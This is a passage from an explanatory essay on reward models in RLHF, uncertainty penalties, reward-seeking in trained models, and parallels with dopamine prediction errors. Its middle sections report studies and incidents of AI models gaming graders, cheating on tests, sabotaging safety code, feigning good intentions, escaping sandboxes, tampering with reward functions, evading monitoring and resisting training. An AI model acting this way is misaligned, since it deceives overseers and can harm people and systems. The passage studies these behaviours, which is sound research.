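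$T$ stands for the reward model's features, $P$ for the predictor's output and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. They tested this with best-of-N, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the responses. The predictor trained only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard mostly tests other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

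| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar response worked best. On BBH-Hard, selecting by the reward model's score reached at most 17.3% accuracy at any N, including N = 1, where nothing is selected, so an unselected answer is correct at most 17.3% of the time. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1% at N = 512, so familiarity helped find correct answers. Adding the reward model's score halved that accuracy, to 11.0%. On these tasks, the score therefore made selection from 512 answers worse, and no uncertainty penalty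 can correct such a score.

Favoring familiar answers may have helped partly because typical answers follow the format that the prompts requested for the final answer. In one published example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without that format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing well-formatted answers rather than from detecting bad reasoning. Format would matter less in open-ended conversation.

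The reward model's features worked better as a prediction target than RND's random network. On GSM8K at N = 512, they gave 81.0% accuracy, while the random network gave at most 74.9%. A more accurate predictor didn't help. One version reproduced the features with about half the error of simpler versions but gave slightly lower accuracy. It also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well, and the warning signal is only useful if the predictor fails on those.

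Reversing the sign also changes the effect of randomness. An agent penalized for prediction errors would stay away from the noisy television that traps a curious agent. The corresponding mistake for a cautious language model would be to avoid good text that is hard to predict, such as an original poem.

These results are for best-of-N, where the policy never changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy would train against both the score and the penalty, and it might find overrated responses whose features the predictor reproduces well.

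### Trusting uncertain scores less during training

Pan and colleagues propose a correction for GRPO. Their reward model estimates an interval for each reward, and they treat a wide interval as a sign of a noisy score. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the scores in the group, which leaves an estimate of the real differences, $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$. The advantage of response $i$ is then

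$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

where $\mu$ is now the group's average score. The fraction is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a noisy one. This neither attracts the policy to uncertain responses nor repels it from them. It makes the policy learn less from them, whether their scores are high or low.

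In their group of four answers to a prompt for a brief tip, ordinary GRPO gives the padded response an advantage of +1.66 and the good, concise one −0.15. If the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three each have a variance of 1, the padded response's advantage falls to +0.40, but the concise response's also falls, to −0.22. This is because the formula still compares the concise response with the group's average, which the padded response has inflated. Training would reinforce the padded response less but would still make the concise one less likely. Giving the padded response less weight in the average as well could correct this.

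Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they don't train a policy with it. They measure how well the reward model predicts existing ratings on the half of the test data where it is most confident. On one dataset, it explained 54.3% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best other method. They leave online RLHF to future work and warn that the intervals may become unreliable when the policy moves far from the training data, where developers need them most.

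Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda\,(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimate of an ensemble, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among its members, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between simulated annotators. The constants $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the discount. Singha tested the method in grid worlds and on simulated robots. On the largest grid, three squares were traps that gave a misleading reward of 4 points per visit, while the real goal gave 10. The method reduced trap visits over 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274.

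The average reward per episode fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of this drop is intended, because the higher figure came mostly from traps. But 274 visits are still worth about 11 points per episode, so the agent lost around 10 points elsewhere. It seems to have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

Division would also cause trouble in RLHF, where the scores have no natural zero. With $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ at 1 and no disagreement between annotators, the unfamiliar response in the first table gets $1/2 = 0.5$ and the familiar one $0.8/1.1 = 0.73$. Subtracting 3 points from every score changes none of the preferences that the reward model predicts. But division now gives $-2/2 = -1$ and $-2.2/1.1 = -2$, so the unfamiliar response ranks higher. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing avoids this problem.

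### The good answers that pessimism loses

Excellent answers are often unusual too. In the earlier best-of-N example, the responses that cite an invented study (score 3, true reward −1) are as rare as the excellent ones (2 on both), while ordinary responses have 0 on both. A penalty based only on rarity takes the same number of points from each rare kind. At N = 288, this gives:

| Penalty on rare responses | Picks a bad response | Picks an excellent response | Average true reward |
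|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 25% | 19% | 0.13 |
| Between 2 and 3 points | 25% | 0% | −0.25 |
| More than 3 points | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A moderate penalty is the worst choice here because it pushes the excellent responses below the ordinary ones while the responses with invented studies still rank highest. A large penalty prevents the harm but also removes all the benefit of search. A penalty can do better only if it is larger for responses that the reward model overrates. For example, subtracting 2 points from the responses with invented studies and 0.5 from the excellent ones would rank the excellent ones highest and raise the average true reward to 0.31.

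An earlier method by Huang and colleagues keeps the selected responses close to the starting model's overall distribution. Yu and colleagues object that this treats all unusual responses alike, even where the reward model judges them correctly, and so misses better answers that are only slightly unusual. A penalty based on the reward model's features can be more selective, but it still measures how unfamiliar a response is, not whether its score is too high.

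Some methods combine caution with a separate reward for variety. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image generators, describes one called GARDO, which penalises images whose reward is very uncertain and gives extra reward for diversity. A model trained this way can look for different good images among those the reward model scores reliably, but it still gives up good ones outside that range.

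Pessimism during data collection can permanently exclude good responses. If the penalty for uncertainty keeps the policy from producing a kind of response, people never compare it with others, so the uncertainty about its reward never falls and the penalty stays. The developers then can't tell whether they have excluded a flaw or a better way to answer. If only the released policy is pessimistic, people can still compare such responses during data collection, and a good one can lose its penalty in a later round.

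## Does a trained model still seek reward or novelty after training?

After training, a model normally gets no score for its answers, so if it keeps doing what scored well in training, the cause is in its parameters. Training may have left only habits, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which don't require a goal. Or it may have left a general tendency to work out what a grader would approve of and do it. The two can produce identical behavior during training, but they lead to different behavior when the reward is missing, wrong or open to tampering.

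### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

In 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people often mistake reward for what a trained agent wants. He claimed that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake and above everything else. He also claimed that reward is a mechanism for shaping a network's computations, not a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations it uses to recognise trash, head for it and put it away, but doesn't give the agent a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away.

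The training update supports his description of the mechanism. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $A$ for the advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make response $y$ more likely. The reward enters only through $A$, a single number that determines how far they move and whether they move forwards or backwards. The policy writes its response from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the score is not among them. A network could therefore reach high scores without ever representing reward.

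The same formula allows a reply to Turner. The update strengthens whatever computation made the rewarded response likely. A language model has read about graders and test suites, so it can guess how a task will be scored. If that guess leads to a response that scores well, training strengthens the guessing too. This can't happen in an agent that has only seen Atari screens, because it has no concept of a grader.

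Some models do reason about what a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an example from late in one model's training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

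Turner's account of how reward acts can be right even if his prediction about what it produces is wrong, because the same mechanism could produce either a model that aims to collect trash or one that aims at the score for collecting it.

### Which motives does training select for?

Under the behavioural selection model, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, we should expect AI systems to have motives that lead to behaviour that gets those same motives selected. This principle covers both outcomes. A motive here is something in the network that steers many different choices, with no implication of feelings.

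Suppose nine coding tasks in ten have sound tests, while the tenth has a faulty test that only a trick will pass. Three models that can all do the work would then compare as follows:

| What steers the model | Sound test | Faulty test | In use, with no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | Passes | Fails | Does the work |
| Doing the work, plus a memorised trick | Passes | Passes | Does the work, but uses the trick when a similar test turns up |
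| Getting the grader's approval | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether it believes something is grading it |

All three models earn the same reward on the sound tests, so these tests don't favour any of them. The faulty tests lower the average reward of the model that does what the user asked to 0.9, while the other two average 1. Memorising the trick and pursuing approval earn the same reward, so which of them develops depends on which the network learns more easily. Memorising gets harder as the number of different tricks grows.

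It is plausible that one training task in ten is faulty. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, which consist of tasks and the programs that score them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of these environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

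Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that reward-seeking is a natural candidate for a trained model's goal because it is simple and leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. Other goals closely tied to being selected share these advantages, and Redwood calls models with any such goal fitness-seekers. A schemer behaves well in training as a means to a different, longer-term goal. The discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes a guess that a fitness-seeker would probably behave in use much as it did in training, while a misaligned schemer is close to the worst case.

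Real models may not fit either type. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculated that current systems try to look as if they have performed well on many kinds of task, and that much of this comes from a jumble of motives rather than one aim. Selection during training also doesn't fully explain an AI's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change them.

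Observing a model's behavior often isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. This could be a habit carried over from tasks that did mention one, or the model may have come to assume that someone is always checking. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments, which was sensible under either explanation. *From personas to intentions* argues that distinguishing such motives requires evidence from inside the network or experiments that put the motives in conflict.

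### Setting the grader against other authorities

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. They measure it experimentally by changing that belief.

They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks written as though an invented fact were true. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

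$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the leadership's has a gap of −100. A model that uses comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of what it has read has a gap of 0, because its own style preference cancels out. Naming an opposing authority also matters, because without one, a model that switched to comprehensions might have inferred that everyone likes them.

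Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

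The effect also appeared in a test of honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

The measure also gave the expected results on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. That training raised the gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, in which cheating was less firmly established.

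This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce more than a set of separate habits. It doesn't refute Turner's claim about intrinsic value, because the definition also covers a model that seeks approval only as a means, for example to avoid being modified. The o3 checkpoints also came before safety training, so their gaps are weak evidence about the released model. The experiment measures whose wishes the model follows when it believes something is grading it, so we still don't know what it does when it is sure that nothing is.

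Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may habitually skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes good behaviour scores well.

### When cheating in training spreads

Another way to find out what a model has learned from a reward is to let it cheat in training and then test it on something unrelated. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on coding tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

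At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to the training. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear better-intentioned than it was. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

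Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the cheating increased the wider misbehaviour.

The same act was rewarded in each case, so the reward alone can't explain the difference, but Turner's picture offers an explanation. When the model has permission to cheat, the computation that leads to cheating can be "do what the instructions allow". Without permission, it has to be closer to "do it although it is wrong", and strengthening that computation affects much more than coding. This also means the wider misbehaviour isn't necessarily reward-seeking, since the model wasn't rewarded for lying about its goals.

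Outside replications have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned across simulated scenarios. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

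They then tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model described reward hacking favorably and defended it in debate, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. If the documents had no effect, all four runs with them would score above the other five by chance once in 126 times.

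In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. But the documents couldn't remove the model's existing association between cheating and being bad. A model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predict what it will learn from cheating.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026 by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, found a weaker effect in four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but this didn't consistently lead to other misbehaviour. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of runs of one scenario, but its misalignment rate was at most 5.5% on each of three other tests.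 The largest model's misalignment hardly changed when the prompt described how to cheat. Inoculation prompts gave no clear benefit, and models trained with them had the highest misalignment rates in two scenarios.

Golechha and colleagues suspected that their three tricks were too easy to memorise. They thought a model trained on a greater variety might learn to seek reward in general, and that this might make it more misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, published by Yudelson and Ivanov in June 2026, bears on both ideas. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a diverse set of hackable coding environments. The cheating carried over to new environments with a different structure, and both models sought reward more than they had before training. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model showed the extreme misbehaviour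 of Anthropic's 2025 model, so a model can evidently learn to seek reward in general without becoming broadly malicious.

Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026 used more realistic material, training a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that either a model had exploited in an actual training run or reviewers had found to be hackable. Anthropic says the trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and kept trying to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the cybersecurity simulations.

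Most of these actions helped raise the score, unlike the lies of 2025. Tampering with the reward function is especially hard to explain as a memorised coding trick. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws. The experiment therefore shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training does. Anthropic's short account also gives no rates. The company says that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward-seeking.

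### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

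An agent that only wanted to do the task properly would have little reason to study how the scorer works, so this looks like a search aimed at the score. But it doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal of scoring well. Within a test, succeeding at the assigned task also means getting a passing score, so an agent that pursues any assigned task too single-mindedly could behave the same way and stop pursuing the score when the task ends. Evidence of a lasting goal would have to come from behavior across different tasks, including some that aren't scored.

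Anthropic reached a similarly narrow conclusion about four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It describes the models as reckless, meaning they kept trying to solve their task even when this could do harm, and it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. It also reran one of the incidents, involving Claude Mythos 5, with altered evidence. The model kept attacking despite stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is evidence against an overriding drive to finish the test, but a reward-seeking model might also stop if it concluded that a grader would now want it to.

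Both investigations rely partly on the reasoning models write before they act, which can mislead. In two comparisons, Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a stronger KL penalty more often wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. They ran too few experiments to be sure the penalty was the cause.

### Do finished models look for anything new?

A finished model may try an unusual option by chance, because it needs information, or because it prefers what is new. These are easy to confuse in a single choice but not over several. Suppose option A has paid off in 12 of 20 tries and option B in one of two. If every payoff rate was equally likely at first, there is a 35% chance that B pays off more than 60% of the time. How often a model should pick B depends on how many choices it has left:

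| Why the model picks B | One choice left | Fifty choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Random variety | Picks B now and then | Picks B just as often |
| Information-seeking | Picks A | Tries B early, then keeps whichever is better |
| Taste for novelty | Picks B | Picks B until it is no longer new |

A higher temperature produces only random variety, so a chatbot that gives five different answers to the same question isn't showing curiosity.

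Researchers have tested language models on choices like these, called bandit tasks, by describing the options and past results in the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of its past results. Most other setups settled on an option early and never went back to the best one.

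*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) examined why language models explore too little, using Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit tasks. Even the larger models kept choosing the option with the best rewards so far and left up to 55% of the options untried. The main problem was that the models didn't act on what they knew. When they had to apply the upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options, 87% of their written reasoning was correct. Yet even after correct reasoning, they picked the option with the best record 58% of the time and the option the rule favored only 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the bandit tasks made the models explore more, so a reward can also teach a model to explore.

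*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with people in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more. The weaker models chose mainly by uncertainty and gave little weight to how many further combinations a new element might allow.

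These models are all old now, and their greediness may not carry over to current agents, which can work on a problem for many hours. Anthropic notes that when agents can't complete a task as set, they often look for other ways to do it. In one incident, Anthropic found that an internal research model had spent a significant amount of time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. The model was seeking information, but it misread what it found and concluded that it was looking at a replica of the entire internet.

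These results don't show that models prefer novelty for its own sake, because in each case the new information could have helped with the model's task. Training with a novelty bonus can leave a lasting habit of trying more approaches to hard problems, as it did for the model trained on logic puzzles, but that habit is not a preference for novelty itself. To test for such a preference, researchers would have to offer a model something new that was of no use to its task.

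Exploration also matters during training, because training can reinforce only what the model samples. *Exploration Hacking* describes models that were deliberately made to resist training by withholding exploration.

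## What does dopamine's prediction error share with the signals in RLHF?

Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine across many regions of the forebrain. Recordings from monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s suggested that most of these neurons responded to the difference between the reward an animal got and the reward it had expected. In RLHF, the advantage measures such a difference. Popular accounts treat dopamine as the brain's reward itself, which would make the reward model its counterpart instead.

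Dopamine's prediction error and the signals in RLHF resemble each other because both ideas come from the psychology of animal learning. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because it already expects the food when it sees the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and they concluded from it that animals learn when events violate their expectations. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces how Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into a learning algorithm for machines in the 1980s, and how neuroscientists later found that the activity of dopamine neurons closely matches the algorithm's error.

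### The temporal-difference error

The algorithm, temporal-difference learning, predicts the total reward still to come from each moment onwards. Checking a prediction against that total would mean waiting until the end, so the algorithm compares each prediction with the next one instead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error $\delta_t$ is the reward received, plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction. It is positive when things go better than predicted or start to look better, and negative when they go worse or start to look worse. The algorithm then multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to the current prediction.

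Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The light comes on at random times, so the prediction just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Prediction once the light is on | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4, juice comes | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
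| 4, no juice | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

With each trial, the error at the juice halves, and the error at the light grows by the amount the error at the juice fell. No reward arrives with the light, but the light raises the prediction of reward, and that rise is a positive error. If the juice then fails to come, the error is negative and as large as the prediction was.

### What the monkeys' neurons did

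Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that this pattern matched the firing of dopamine neurons. Monkeys learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened at that moment to cause the dip, so the brain must have predicted when the juice would come. Juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back.

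These recordings show a correlation, but later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe one by Steinberg and colleagues, who repeated the blocking experiment with rats and artificially activated their dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the added cue even though they fully expected the reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error. Many laboratories have replicated the original finding in other tasks and species. However, not all dopamine neurons behave this way, and rival theories of dopamine exist.

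Some dopamine responses seem not to fit the prediction-error account. *Dopamine* (Kakade and Dayan, 2002) discusses an experiment with two doors, one that always had food behind it and one that never did. When the empty door opened, a dopamine neuron fired a brief burst and then its activity dipped. Kakade and Dayan suggest that the monkey knows for a split second that a door has opened but not which one. If the food is worth 2 and both doors are equally likely to open, the prediction first rises from 0 to 1. It then rises to 2 for the door with food or falls back to 0 for the empty one. The empty door produces an error of +1 followed by −1, which matches the burst and the dip.

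### Why the counterpart is the advantage

Schultz and colleagues list what a brain needs to compute this error: a measure of the reward's value, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the result to the areas that make the predictions. RLHF has similar parts:

| Part | Dopamine model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the outcome | Measure of the juice's value | Reward model's score | Reward model's score |
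| Prediction | Learned value of the current moment | Value network's estimate | Average score of the group |
| Error | Dopamine firing above or below its normal rate | Advantage | Advantage |
| What the error changes | Predictions and probably the choice of actions | Value network and policy | Policy |

The reward model corresponds to whatever evaluates the juice before the dopamine neurons respond. The same score can have opposite effects, depending on what score was expected. Training makes a response that scores 3 more likely if the expected score was 1, and less likely if the expected score was 4.

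Kakade and Dayan explain why prediction errors are also useful for choosing actions. The value of a situation is an average over the actions the agent might take there, so a positive error suggests that the chosen action was better than average. Actor-critic algorithms use the error to improve both the predictions (the critic) and the choice of actions (the actor). In PPO, the policy is the actor and the value network is the critic.

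The value network can make a new prediction after every token. Take a response of three tokens, with predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before each of them and a final score of 1. Without discounting or a KL penalty, the errors are:

- first token: $0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2$
- second token: $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$
- third token: $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$

The errors add up to 0.5, the final score minus the original prediction. PPO usually computes a token's advantage from the error at that token and the later errors, giving later ones less weight. This per-token error is the closest match in language-model training to the dopamine signal. If responses with a certain opening tend to score well, the value network learns to predict a high score once it processes that opening. The positive error then moves from the end of the response to the opening, as the monkeys' dopamine burst moved from the juice to the light.

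GRPO shares less with the dopamine signal. Its group average is a prediction only in that it serves as the expected score for the prompt. The algorithm calculates this average after the rollouts finish and then discards it, so it learns no prediction from one round to the next. It also makes no predictions partway through a response. Nothing in GRPO therefore corresponds to the burst at the light or the dip when a reward fails to come. The remaining similarity is that an outcome as good as expected produces no learning, which is why four rollouts with equal scores leave the policy unchanged.

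The difference shows if developers add five points to every score. GRPO's advantages stay the same because the group average also rises by five. PPO's value network still predicts the old scores, so most responses get a positive advantage until the network learns the new ones (unless the developers recentre the advantages, as they often do). Dopamine neurons should behave like PPO. If the monkey's juice portions suddenly grew, the bursts should return until the monkey came to expect the larger portions.

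Dopamine neurons respond in the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, so their firing indicates how much better things are than expected but not what was better. Schultz and colleagues warn that an agent with only such a signal might learn to approach food when thirsty. The advantage in RLHF has the same limitation, so a compliment can get the same credit as the correct answer that follows it.

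A prediction error also can't correct a mistaken evaluation. If the reward model overrates a habit, the habit's advantage is zero once the policy has settled into it, because the score matches the prediction even though both are too high.

This is a reason to be careful about calling reward hacking a form of addiction. Drugs such as cocaine prolong the effect of dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a much-debated theory that explains addiction by prediction errors that grow without limit. Under that theory the error signal is faulty, whereas in reward hacking the evaluation produces a wrong score and the algorithm correctly computes the advantage from it.

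### A bonus for novelty

Dopamine neurons also fire at new things that have never come with a reward, though usually only for the first few presentations. The temporal-difference model doesn't explain this if the prediction for a new cue starts at 0, because the cue then produces no error.

In *Dopamine Bonuses* (2000), Kakade and Dayan proposed that dopamine neurons combine the error in predicting real rewards with a bonus that encourages exploration, an idea they developed in their 2002 paper. They consider both exploration bonuses, which add to the reward as novelty bonuses in video games do, and shaping bonuses, which add to the value of a state and leave the best policy unchanged.

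Exploration bonuses and shaping bonuses should produce different dopamine responses. With no discounting, an exploration bonus of 1 for a new picture gives a prediction error of +1 when the picture appears. A shaping bonus of 1 gives +1 when the picture appears and −1 when it disappears, for a total of zero. Kakade and Dayan note that dopamine neurons sometimes respond to a new stimulus by firing faster and then slower than normal. This fits a shaping bonus, but the experiment with the two doors shows that brief uncertainty about what the stimulus is can produce the same pattern.

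Kakade and Dayan propose that dopamine's prediction error combines reward with a novelty bonus. In some language-model training, engineers similarly add a novelty bonus to the score before computing the advantage, so the advantage reflects both quality and novelty. Ordinary RLHF does not include this bonus.

### What novelty is worth to people

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people act on such a bonus. Fifteen adults each completed 300 trials in a brain scanner. In each trial, they chose one of four landscape photographs and won either £1 or nothing. Each photograph had a fixed chance of winning, on average about one in three, which they could learn only by choosing it. In a fifth of the trials, another photograph replaced one of the four.

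Before the scan, participants had looked at half of the 64 photographs several times without learning anything about their payoffs. When one of these appeared as an option, it was as likely to win, on average, as a photograph they had never seen, and its chance of winning was just as uncertain. Any preference for the new photographs therefore had to come from their newness.

The researchers fitted the participants' choices with a prediction-error model like the one in the juice example, but let new and familiar photographs start with different predictions. The best-fitting starting predictions were £0.41 for new photographs and £0.37 for familiar ones, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. This bonus should raise the prediction error when someone chooses a new photograph and lower it when the result appears. The average photograph paid £0.33, so the first result for a new one would fall 8 pence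 short of the prediction on average, compared with 4 pence for a familiar one.

Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, tracked both the ordinary prediction error and the extra part due to novelty. This activity rose and then fell after someone chose a new photograph, as the model implies. Participants whose choices showed a larger novelty bonus also had a stronger novelty response in parts of the ventral striatum and midbrain.

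The effect was small and varied widely between people, from 17% below the value of a familiar photograph to 53% above it. The scanner measured changes in blood flow but couldn't show whether dopamine caused them. Wittmann and colleagues think it did, because drugs that act on dopamine change prediction-error signals in this region. The choices are easier to interpret. Participants treated newness as a sign that an option was worth trying, even though it wasn't one in this experiment. The researchers call this a plausible shortcut because unfamiliar things in nature are usually uncertain.

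### From novelty to uncertainty

A better rule would give a bonus for uncertainty about an option's average reward. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, propose how the brain might compute one from a novelty signal. Their model has two pathways through the striatum. Better-than-expected results mainly strengthen one, and worse-than-expected results mainly strengthen the other. The difference between the two strengths gives the average reward $Q$, and their sum gives the spread $S$, meaning how much the reward varies. At the moment of choice, dopamine boosts the first pathway and dampens the second, which makes the value of an option roughly

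$$Q + \lambda D S$$

where $D$ is the dopamine level and $\lambda$ a constant.

The spread alone would be a poor bonus because it doesn't shrink with experience. A slot machine's payouts stay variable however often someone plays it, but uncertainty about the average payout shrinks with the number of tries $n$, in proportion to $S/\sqrt n$. If a dopamine signal started high for a new option and faded like $1/\sqrt n$, multiplying the spread by that signal would give this uncertainty. With a spread of 2 and $\lambda$ at 1, the bonus would be 2 after one try, 1 after four and 0.2 after 100. The model would then work much like the upper-confidence rule.

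In simulations, strategies based on the model performed better overall than other exploration algorithms, including classic versions of the upper-confidence rule. When fitted to people's choices, they gave results similar to those of more idealised models. Wang and colleagues compared the novelty signal their model requires with recordings of dopamine neurons and adjusted the model to match them better, so the match is not an independent test of the model. The model shows that a fading novelty signal could guide exploration efficiently, but not that the brain uses it this way. In the model, dopamine changes the choice the animal is about to make, whereas the advantage only changes the policy after a response is complete.

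### Novelty in one part of the striatum

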